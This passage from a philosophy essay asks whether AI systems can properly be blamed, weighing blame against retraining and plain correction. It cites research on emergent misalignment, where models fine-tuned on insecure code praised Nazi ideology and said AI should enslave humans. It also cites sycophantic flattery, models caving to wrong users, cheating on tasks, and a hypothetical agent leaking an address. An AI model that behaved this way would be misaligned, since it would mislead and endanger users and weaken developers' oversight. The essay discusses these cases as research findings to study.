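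Another model judged whether the problem was fixed, and its verdicts agreed only weakly with a human's on these real conversations. They agreed much more closely on answers into which the researchers had inserted an error. Feedback helped on those answers too, raising the larger model's success rate from 86.3 to 95.6 percent and the smaller one's from 42.7 to 77.9 percent.

*Feedback Friction* (2025), an earlier study, reported less encouraging results. Models tried to solve problems, received feedback from another model that had access to nearly complete correct answers, and tried again. They often failed to incorporate all of the feedback, and this failure explained most of the remaining errors.

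Both experiments tested criticism, but neither compared an angry complaint with a calm one, so they provide no evidence that resentment does more than pointing out that an answer is wrong.

Retraining has also become easier, at least for faults that researchers know how to measure. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for ways to reduce ten failures in small open models, including deception, revealing private information and deferring to a user's mistaken belief. The agents read earlier research, proposed training methods and tested them. Each method got about 30 minutes of training on one processor. The researchers rejected any method that significantly lowered the model's scores in general knowledge, math or following instructions.

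For all ten failures, the agents' top method improved the model on a test the agents had never seen. The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. Experienced human researchers had proposed ideas for seven of the failures. On those seven, the agents' best method beat the best human one, though the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing results. An agent cost roughly $4 an hour to run.

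These results support the second premise up to a point, but the methods reduced the failures without eliminating them. In two comparison runs on caving in to users, the agents' full setup closed only 23 and 29 percent of the gap between the original model and a perfect score. Chen and colleagues also note that their methods may have damaged abilities they didn't measure, and that they didn't test whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

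Some faults have no good test. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that automated research on such faults could contain serious errors that neither people nor AI agents notice, leaving everyone confident that they have fixed a model when they haven't. A developer in that position may have a more powerful tool than the user has, but no way to tell whether it has worked.

### What else retraining changes

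Real fine-tuning can have much stranger side effects than the slight decline in other abilities in the invented pharmacy example. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which the answers contained security flaws. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to 20 percent of selected questions, most of which had nothing to do with programming. For example, it praised Nazi ideology and claimed that AI should enslave humans. The original model never gave such answers to these questions. The rate rose to about 50 percent with the more capable GPT-4.1.

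This is a good reason to be careful with fine-tuning, but it doesn't show that fine-tuning in general causes broad misbehavior. The researchers were training the model to do something bad. When they trained models on secure code instead, the broad misbehavior did not appear. It was also less extensive when the user in the training examples had asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching.

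Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) confirmed this more widely in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*. They fine-tuned eight models on thirteen datasets known to cause broad misbehavior. For twelve of the datasets, they also trained control models on good answers to the same questions, and these showed almost no such effect. So a developer who corrects a model with good examples need not expect the training to cause broad misbehavior.

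Developers don't always know which behavior they are rewarding when they train a model. In 2025 and 2026, OpenAI's models developed a habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), the company had trained its models to adopt a "Nerdy" personality when users selected it, and the scoring for that personality happened to favor metaphors about creatures. The personality produced only 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses but two thirds of its mentions of goblins. During training, though, the mentions increased by nearly the same proportion when the personality was switched off, so the habit had spread beyond the setting in which OpenAI rewarded it.

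A method can also reduce one fault and increase another. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, studied training that makes a model's answers agree with one another, using the model's own outputs instead of correct answers supplied by people. They applied seven such methods to 108 models they had deliberately given various faults. The training generally reduced cheating on tasks and the kind of broad misbehavior that Betley and colleagues found. But it made models more likely to agree with users who were wrong, and no method reduced that fault in more than 42 percent of runs. Chen and colleagues guarded against a similar risk when they had an agent correct an early version of a much larger model, Claude Opus 4.8. The agent had to work on all ten failures at once, and they rejected any method that significantly worsened one of them.

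Developers can repair a damaged model, but the repair is sometimes incomplete. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) took versions of GPT-4o that had become broadly misaligned after training on insecure code, and trained them on 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation. The models then passed the standard tests almost perfectly, but when the researchers asked the same questions in a format that resembled computer code, 0.41 percent of the answers were still bad. A developer who ran only the standard tests would have missed this small remaining problem.

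Changing a model's internal activity directly has had mixed results. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), researchers pushed a misaligned model's activations toward honesty as it wrote. The share of misaligned answers fell from 40.7 percent to 24.2 percent with one method and 20.8 percent with another. It had been zero before the bad training. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), removing one pattern of activity during fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7 percent to none. This prevented misalignment rather than repairing it, so it would help only developers who knew in advance that their training data might do harm.

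Developers can choose between these tools, and for known faults one of them will usually do more good than scolding. But the strict version of the argument requires that one of them work better than criticism in every case, and that doesn't follow.

### Developers and users

A means is available to a person only if that person can use it. In the argument so far, "available" has meant only that somebody can use it. The pharmacy's developers can retrain the model, while the customer can criticize it and perhaps press a thumbs-down button.

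OpenAI's response to a faulty update in April 2025 shows how many ways a developer can correct a model. The update had made ChatGPT flatter its users and encourage their doubts, anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company first changed the written instructions the model receives before each conversation, which quickly reduced the problem. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Users could do neither, so a man whom the model had praised for a foolish business plan could only tell it to stop.

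He could also have pressed thumbs-down, but that would change the model's weights only if the developer used the rating in training, along with everyone else's. OpenAI had started using such ratings as an additional reward in that update. The company thinks they probably made the flattery worse, because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. Ratings from people who enjoyed the praise could have outweighed the man's thumbs-down.

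Written complaints contain more information, though users rarely write detailed ones. *Feedback by Design* (2026) describes ratings and short replies as noisy, sparse and too coarse to convey much beyond yes or no. Evaluations can also miss the value of a good complaint. Don-Yehiya and colleagues studied real conversations where the larger model had fixed the problem only when it saw the user's complaint. When they asked another model to choose the better answer, it picked the corrected one just 34 percent of the time. A developer who relied on that model's choices could conclude that the complaints were useless.

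The second premise is therefore false for most users if "available" means available to them. But a theorist can restate the argument with plain correction, rather than direct modification, as the alternative to blame. Instead of calling the model careless, the pharmacy's customer could write, "You left out the alcohol warning. Please check for one each time." If this works just as well as a reproach and takes less effort, plain correction dominates blame for her, even though she can't change the weights.

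That is probably the best version of the argument for someone in a conversation with a current model. It depends on the claim that a reproach adds nothing useful, which researchers could test by giving models the same correction with and without the anger. If angry corrections worked better, anger would be the right response under the theory, at least when it had no worse effects elsewhere. A user who wants to protest against what happened, or to show other people her position, has an aim that neither retraining nor plain correction serves.

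Developers sometimes have to rely on words as well. GPT-5.5 was already in training when OpenAI found the source of the goblins, so the company added an instruction to its coding tool to suppress them. Such an instruction can replace retraining, but it isn't blame, because it doesn't accuse the model of anything.

### Systems that remember criticism

Criticism did so little in the pharmacy example partly because its effect ended with the conversation. Some AI systems keep notes that they reread later. Chen and colleagues built agents that started afresh for each attempt, but each agent had a file recording what it had tried and how well it had scored. A similar file could record a user's complaints.

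Suppose the pharmacy's model has such a memory, and the customer also collects medicines for her elderly parents. Over the next year she asks 30 more questions about medicines that don't mix with alcohol. If the note keeps the rate of missing warnings at 2 percent, her criticism prevents 30 × 0.18 = 5.4 missing warnings instead of 0.36. That is still far fewer than 950 a week, but her criticism poses no risk to other customers. If the pharmacy's 40 assistants shared one memory, a single complaint could improve all of them.

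Memory can preserve bad corrections too. If the customer insists that a glass of wine is fine with her father's sleeping pills, and the model changes its answer to agree and saves the claim, her father may get dangerous advice for months. OpenAI found that stored information about users sometimes made flattery worse, though it had no evidence that this happened generally.

A memory also gives the user an alternative to blaming the system. If she can open the notes and type "always check for an alcohol warning", she can modify the system directly, without reproaching it and hoping that it writes down the right lesson. The more a system's memory works like an editable list, the less reason she has to change it through blame. But this argument would be weaker for a system that learned from experience in a way nobody could easily inspect or edit. Blame might then be one of the few tools its users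 had, as it is with people.

### Pointless or misplaced

If the argument succeeds, and some form of modification is always a better way to improve AI systems than blame, it would follow that blaming them is a poor way to improve them. It would not follow that they are unfit targets of blame, and the same is true of scolding dogs.

Gogoshin reports that Dennett defends holding people responsible as "the best game in town" for reducing wrongdoing while keeping down the costs of enforcement and punishment. This defense compares practices, so its result can change when a new one becomes available. If a new practice were more reliable and cost less, Dennett's argument would give people a reason to adopt it, but it would not show that they had been wrong about who could properly be blamed.

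A human example makes this clearer. Graham mocks his wife's accent in front of their friends because it gets a laugh. He knows that it humiliates her, and he could stop if he tried. A company now sells a pill that makes people like him considerate. It is cheap, works after one dose, lasts for life and has no side effects. Being angry with Graham takes longer and often fails, so the pill is better than blame in every respect that matters to his future behavior.

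His wife could still properly blame him on the drive home. If the pill made him an unfit target for blame, he would have become exempt when the pharmacy started selling it, although nothing about him had changed. It is more natural to think that the pill gives his wife another option and leaves him just as blameworthy as before.

Other people can retrain an AI system, just as they could change Graham. If the possibility of changing Graham safely and easily does not make him unfit for blame, the possibility of retraining an AI system does not by itself make it unfit for blame either.

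The existence of a pill doesn't excuse Graham, even though a pill suggests an illness and people excuse the sick. If he had a brain tumor that made him cruel, his wife might well stop blaming him. But the tumor would excuse him because it interfered with his ability to behave decently, and it would do so even if no treatment existed. The example assumes that he has that ability. If anything, an easy cure could make matters worse for him, since he could also be blamed for not taking it. An AI system ordinarily has no such choice, because it can't decide to have itself retrained.

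A more serious objection is that Graham has a right to refuse the pill. Slipping it into his coffee would wrong him, so it may not count as an available alternative to blame. Perhaps blame remains appropriate only because his wife isn't allowed to use the better tool, whereas developers need no permission from a language model. The objection fails if Graham is willing. Suppose he agrees in the car to take the pill as soon as they get home. His wife now has a permissible way to ensure he never does it again, but he still owes her an apology for the evening.

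Modification could matter in another way once somebody carries it out. If developers rewrote a model's values every week, people might doubt that those values were the model's own, as they might with the surgeon's implant. But the mere possibility of changing the values does not raise this doubt.

Several forward-looking theories can accept all this. Graham can still respond to his wife's anger once the pill is available, so he can still count as responsible on Schlick's, Smart's and Jefferson's theories. Defenders of each theory can add that the pill is a better way to improve him. A theorist has a problem only if they make "nothing else would work better" a condition on who can be blamed, because then every new treatment would shrink the class of responsible people.

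Altehenger and Menges call blame fully appropriate only if it is fitting and deserved as well as permissible, all things considered. Blaming a small child, they suggest, may be permissible because it does some good, even though the child isn't fully blameworthy. Graham is the opposite case once he has agreed to take the pill. His wife's blame fits what he did, but the pill may do most of the good her blame could do, and do it better.

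This shows that a critic who wants to exclude AI systems from blame has to point to something they lack, such as moral sensitivity, and not to how easily developers can change them. The thermostat with the speech classifier supports the same conclusion, since it becomes no more blameworthy when its dial breaks off and scolding is the best way left to adjust it. None of this proves that any AI system is a fit target for blame.

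## Thresholds and degrees

A critic who says that AI systems lack moral sensitivity also has to say how much would be enough, because people have different amounts. Some people usually notice when a friend needs consoling, others hardly ever do, and most fall somewhere in between. On a threshold view, everyone above a certain level of sensitivity is equally fit for blame, and nobody below it is fit at all. On a graded view, fitness rises with sensitivity, so a ten-year-old might be half as fit for blame as her mother.

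### Where to draw the line

The threshold view matches how people treat most adults. They don't usually go easier on a colleague because he is slightly less perceptive than average. John Rawls defended human equality by comparing people to points inside a circle, which are all equally inside it even though some are closer to the center. Similarly, two adults can differ in moral sensitivity and both be fully fit for blame.

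Equal fitness doesn't imply equal blame. A woman who steals a car is more blameworthy than one who steals a pen, even if both have the same abilities. Coates and Swenson report that Fischer and Ravizza think blameworthiness comes in degrees but responsibility itself is all or nothing.

The usual objection to a threshold is that any cut-off looks arbitrary. If responsibility requires responding to a friend's distress in at least 8 of 20 similar situations, someone who responds in 8 is fully fit for blame, while someone who responds in 7 is exempt. The law draws lines like this. In 1993, two ten-year-old English boys, Robert Thompson and Jon Venables, abducted and murdered a small child. The age of criminal responsibility in England is ten, so a court could convict them, but it could not have if they had been a year younger. Mark Rowlands, whose view Delon discusses, thinks the boys' motives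 were evil but the boys were too young to be morally responsible.

Courts need a sharp line to treat similar defendants alike. People who blame one another need one less, and a defender of the threshold view can say that the boundary is vague, just as some men are clearly bald even though no exact number of hairs separates them from the rest. This is a fair reply about clear cases, but it doesn't explain why children should go from wholly exempt to fully fit for blame when their abilities grow gradually.

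### Partial blame for children

People often say both that children are not yet responsible and that adults should hold them responsible, because that is how children learn. Vargas can accept both claims because he has a separate test of who is responsible, but Jefferson's definition of a responsible agent makes them incompatible.

Jefferson's solution is that children are partly responsible and that adults hold them partly responsible. When Jane kicks Jimmy, she is less blameworthy than an adult would be, and her parents' blame is milder and includes more explanation. On this view, responses fall on a continuum from moving a one-year-old's hand away to fully resenting an adult. Strawson similarly described the treatment of young children as a "compromise, constantly shifting in one direction", away from the objective attitude and toward ordinary human relationships.

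Some of what looks like partial responsibility may be responsibility for fewer things. The philosopher David DeGrazia, whom Delon quotes, suggests that a being is responsible only for the kinds of action where it can understand a rule and roughly what the rule is for. A six-year-old may understand why she shouldn't hit her brother but not why she shouldn't open her mother's letters. Her father can be stern about the hitting, but he should just explain about the letters. This can't fully explain partial responsibility, because a six-year-old who knows that hitting is wrong still finds it harder than an adult does to stop herself.

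Delon doubts that people can keep their reactions in proportion. They often get angry at children and mentally disabled people whom they ought to exempt. A tired father who means to show Jane a third of the anger he would show an adult may show her all of it. A forward-looking theorist has to count such lapses among the effects of a graded practice, though they don't prove that Jane is fully responsible or wholly exempt.

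### Measuring the degrees

Coates and Swenson combine a minimum with degrees above it. Marcia, who is depressed and breaks her promise to pick up a friend, meets the minimum. So does Thomas, who breaks the same promise to watch one of his favorite movies on television. But Thomas seems more blameworthy, which Coates and Swenson explain by how different things would have had to be for each to go. Marcia would have needed something as dramatic as a fire. Thomas would have gone if he had felt slightly less lazy or if there had been something duller on television.

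A forward-looking theorist can use this measure. If a small change would have got Thomas off the couch, the prospect of a friend's anger might be enough to get him up next time. Marcia's friend would probably do more good by helping her find a doctor than by getting angry at her.

The measure needs a restriction, though. Suppose two women commit identical murders for identical reasons, but an evil neuroscientist was standing by to force one of them to go ahead if she hesitated. Things would have had to be very different for that woman to spare her victim, yet the two are equally blameworthy. Coates and Swenson answer that only the causes that actually led to the act matter, so the neuroscientist, who never intervened, makes no difference.

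Coates and Swenson measure the ability to recognize reasons separately from the readiness to act on them. In their example, Alexandra, who is 14, and Davis, who is 37, have each robbed a convenience store. Both would have walked away if they had noticed the security cameras, so they seem equally ready to act on a reason they recognize. But Alexandra recognizes a narrower range of reasons than Davis and applies them less consistently, which makes her less responsible. Coates and Swenson add that teenagers have trouble controlling their impulses.

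This seems to let bigots off too lightly, since they also fail to recognize moral reasons. Coates and Swenson reply that a man who dulled his own sensitivity by repeatedly choosing to think hateful thoughts is responsible for dulling it, so his responsibility remains high. They accept that a racist in the American South before the Civil War was somewhat less responsible than a racist today, though still blameworthy.

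Nelkin (2016), in *Difficulty and Degrees of Moral Praiseworthiness and Blameworthiness*, argues that blameworthiness depends on more than even a fine-grained measure of reasons-responsiveness captures. It also depends on how difficult the right act would have been and how much the person would have had to sacrifice. Suppose Omar and Ben both fail to visit their father in the hospital. Omar would have missed a football match, while Ben would have lost a day's wages that he needed for rent. A neighbor nearly offered each of them a ride, which would have persuaded either one to go. They are equally reasons-responsive on Coates and Swenson's measure, but Ben seems less blameworthy.

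Coates and Swenson could accept this verdict, because they allow that demanding obligations may reduce responsibility in a separate way. Their real disagreement with Nelkin is about difficulty, which they, unlike her, define as how different things would have had to be. It is unclear how either difficulty or sacrifice applies to a language model. The model loses no wages and needs no obvious effort to add an alcohol warning to an answer. If that made its omissions less excusable than a tired pharmacist's, the model would be more blameworthy than she is, which is a strange result for something that may not be a fit target of blame at all.

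### A small share for the thermostat

A graded view may give simple machines a small share of blame. An ordinary thermostat heating a room at 19 degrees would have stopped if the room had been a degree or two warmer. On a scale that measured only how small a change would have led to different behavior, the thermostat would score higher than Marcia.

Even a system with very little fitness for blame can be more blameworthy than an adult if the harm is serious enough. Suppose that blameworthiness equals fitness multiplied by the seriousness of what happened, and that an adult's fitness is 1 and a spam filter's is 0.001. The filter puts a gas company's warning in the junk folder and a family dies. If the seriousness of this is 20,000, the filter's blameworthiness is 20. A woman who forgets a lunch date, with a seriousness of 5, has a blameworthiness of 5, so the filter is four times as blameworthy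 as she is. A defender could reply that something with so little ability can't do wrong at all, but this reply introduces a threshold.

The mixed view avoids the problem by setting a minimum below which fitness is zero. For example, let *c* be a being's ability on a scale from 0 to 1, and let *m* be the minimum. Above the minimum, fitness could be

(*c* − *m*) / (1 − *m*).

With a minimum of 0.2, a filter at 0.05 has a fitness of 0, a child at 0.6 has 0.5, and an adult at 1 has 1. Nobody can really measure people like this, but the formula shows why the mixed view is less arbitrary than a simple threshold. A child at 0.21 has a fitness of only about 0.01, so exempting her by raising the minimum to 0.22 would change little. Under a simple threshold, the same adjustment would take her from fully fit to exempt.

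A forward-looking theorist can also explain why there should be a threshold for blame. Someone who understands part of an accusation, as Jane does, can learn part of the lesson. The filter understands none of it, so even a very mild reproach would be as useless as a severe one.

### Several kinds of responsibility

People may also use "responsible" for several different things. Gary Watson distinguishes attributability, where an act reflects on someone's character, from accountability, where others can demand better conduct and resent its absence. David Shoemaker adds answerability, where others can sensibly ask why someone did one thing instead of another. Suppose a nurse gossips about a patient. The gossip shows that she is indiscreet, her manager can ask why she didn't keep quiet, and the patient can resent her and expect an apology.

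An agent can have one of these kinds of responsibility without having the others. Some philosophers think that a psychopath's cruelty reflects on his character even if he can't understand a moral demand. Delon finds it odd that some of them deny animals even this kind of responsibility, since some animals may respond properly to moral reasons and a psychopath doesn't.

*Artificial Moral Responsibility* (Tigard 2021) draws on Watson and Shoemaker to argue that people can hold machines responsible in some ways, including sanctions and gradual moral training, but not in others. Tigard admits that this differs from the robust responsibility people ascribe to one another, and compares it with fining corporations, which are unlikely to show the right sort of response.

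The proposal is useful because it lets someone ask an AI agent for its reasons without deciding whether to resent it. But if sanctions that improve a machine's behavior are enough to hold it accountable, the thermostat with the speech classifier can be accountable too. Tigard also notes that sanctions are less likely to work on an AI system that is more intelligent than humans. So the most intelligent machines might be the hardest to hold accountable in this way, whereas people usually become more accountable as they grow up.

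### Six systems and seven conditions

The table applies the conditions proposed so far to an ordinary thermostat, an ordinary spam filter, a pet dog, a toddler of about two and a half, an AI agent built on a language model, and a typical adult. "Disputed" means that philosophers or researchers disagree about whether the system meets the condition at all, not that it meets the condition halfway.

| | Improves when blamed | Responds to reasons in an orderly way | Is moved by what matters morally | Understands moral reasons as moral | Can change because of a good argument | Can give and challenge reasons | Stands behind its claims |
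|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Not met | Not met | Not met | Not met | Not met | Not met | Not met |
| Spam filter | Not met | Disputed | Not met | Not met | Not met | Not met | Not met |
| Dog | Partly met | Partly met | Partly met | Not met | Not met | Not met | Not met |
| Toddler | Met | Partly met | Partly met | Not met | Partly met | Partly met | Not met |
| Language model agent | Partly met | Partly met | Disputed | Disputed | Partly met | Met | Disputed |
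| Adult | Met | Met | Met | Met | Met | Met | Met |

Several entries are judgment calls. In the first column, for example, "partly met" covers both a dog that learns only from well-timed scolding and an agent that usually loses a correction when the conversation ends. Adding a speech classifier to the thermostat would change only its first entry, to "met".

In people, these abilities usually develop together. A toddler who offers her crying brother a toy can't yet argue about fairness, but by the time she can argue about it well, she normally cares about him and can keep a promise to him. Her skill in argument is therefore decent evidence that she has the other abilities. A language model agent can argue well without having had such a childhood, so its skill is much weaker evidence that anyone's distress matters to it.

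This makes it hard to place the agent on a single scale. For example, a ten-year-old might score 5 out of 10 for skill in argument and 7 for concern about others, an adult might score 9 for both, and the agent might score 10 and 2.

| Way of combining the scores | Ten-year-old | Agent | Adult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 6 | 6 | 9 |
| Average, with argument counting double | 5.7 | 7.3 | 9 |
| Lower of the two scores | 5 | 2 | 9 |

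The adult ranks above the child on every method because she is better at both abilities. The agent ranks above, below or level with the child, depending on the method. A theorist can't settle the agent's rank by measuring it more carefully, because the disagreement is about how much each ability should count.

If blame requires all the abilities, it is natural to use the lowest score, because skill in argument can't make up for a lack of concern. *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* argues that being a product of engineering rules robots out altogether. If that is right, no score on any other measure would qualify them for blame.

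Partial blame is also hard to adapt to such an agent. Parents blame Jane mildly and explain a lot because she doesn't yet see why kicking is wrong. An agent that has leaked a customer's address can already write a good explanation of why that was wrong, so an explanation from the customer may add nothing. If the agent lacks concern, or a way to retain the lesson, milder blame doesn't supply that either.

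### The cost of getting it wrong

Since so many of the agent's entries are disputed, people may have to decide how to treat it without knowing whether it is fit for blame. They could mistakenly blame an unfit target or exempt a fit one.

Blaming an unfit target can hurt someone who couldn't have understood the accusation, and it can affect how people treat the target afterwards. Delon describes a study by Piazza, Landy and Goodwin, who found that people give less moral standing to animals they see as harmful, regardless of how intelligent or sentient those animals are. With AI, much of the harm may fall on other people. An AIhub article warns that calling a system a moral agent because it can work independently lets people deflect responsibility. For example, a company whose agent leaks an address would probably prefer that customers blame the agent.

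Exempting someone who is fit to be blamed also does other kinds of harm. Suppose Helen has recovered from a breakdown, but her family still won't blame her for anything. When she insults her sister, they exchange looks and change the subject. They have also stopped taking her complaints and promises seriously, since they see her as someone to manage. Jefferson thinks people should err on the side of holding others responsible. This advice makes sense for human beings if very few of them are exempt, but it gives much less guidance about machines.

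Exempting machines might also leave nobody to blame. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* describes Andreas Matthias's argument that a "responsibility gap" is growing, because as people lose direct control over computer systems, it becomes less reasonable to hold them responsible for those systems. But blaming a machine fills this gap only if the machine is an appropriate target for blame. Otherwise, the customer whose address leaked still has nobody who can answer to her, and she may stop looking for the manager who approved the agent without testing it.

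A simple calculation can compare the two mistakes. Let *p* be the probability that something is a fit target, *U* the cost of blaming it if it is unfit, and *E* the cost of exempting it if it is fit. Blame has the lower expected cost when

*p* > *U* / (*U* + *E*).

If wrongly exempting Helen is three times as bad as wrongly blaming her, her family should blame her when there is more than a 25 percent chance that she is a fit target. If wrongly blaming an AI agent is three times as bad as wrongly exempting it, the threshold rises to 75 percent. The calculation helps people decide what to do, but it doesn't make anyone a fit target. It also leaves out options between blaming and exempting, such as asking the agent for its reasons, checking them against its records and keeping a manager answerable.

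The 75 percent figure also depends on the assumption that an agent loses little when people exempt it. That seems reasonable if the agent doesn't mind how people treat it. But *E* is the cost of exempting an agent that really is a fit target, and such an agent might resent being managed as much as Helen does, in which case its figure could be as low as hers.
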